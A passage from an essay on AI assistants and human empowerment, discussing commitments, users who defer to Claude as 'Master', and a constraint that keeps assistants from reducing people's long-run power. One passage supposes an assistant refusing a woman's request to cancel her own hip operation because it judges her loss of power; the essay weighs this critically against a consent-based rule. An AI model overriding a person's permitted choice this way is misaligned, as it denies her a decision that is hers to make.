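It isn't always good advice, because some commitments are valuable partly for being hard to undo. Bennett and colleagues discuss a man who played video games with a regular competitive team and could not freely leave mid-session. The original researcher saw this as a restriction on his autonomy, but Bennett and colleagues reply that leaving might have gone against his longer-term values, so he could have been true to himself by either staying or leaving. Looking further ahead sometimes helps with such cases.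 A man who gives his wife the key to the drinks cabinet loses an option tonight but may gain many over the next ten years. But people also make commitments that reduce their options even in the long run, and they are entitled to make them.

The right to cancel can also fail to protect people enough. Sharma and colleagues found people who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. All of them could have closed the window, so their formal empowerment was intact. Sharma and colleagues consider this deference a risk, especially without informed consent or safeguards, but they don't assume it harmed these people, since adults sometimes choose to defer to others.

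That suggests making consent a constraint, so that an assistant may increase a person's influence only in ways that person accepts. Heitzig and Potham discuss the reverse constraint, under which an assistant could pursue the goals of the person it serves, but only through actions that don't reduce people's total power in the long run. A woman might want to cancel a hip operation because she has had enough of hospitals. She may be giving up years of walking to the shops, and nobody else gains any power from her decision. Under Heitzig and Potham's constraint, the assistant might have to refuse to cancel the appointment. If consent were the constraint instead, the assistant could tell her what she would be losing and then cancel the appointment.

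Darwall would presumably prefer the second assistant, because it treats the decision as hers. But a resident may agree to whatever the carer proposes because she feels helpless, is afraid of him, or has been told falsely that her cardigan is in the wash. To know whether her consent is meaningful, the assistant would have to know whether she understands the choice and feels free to refuse, and her score in bits measures neither.
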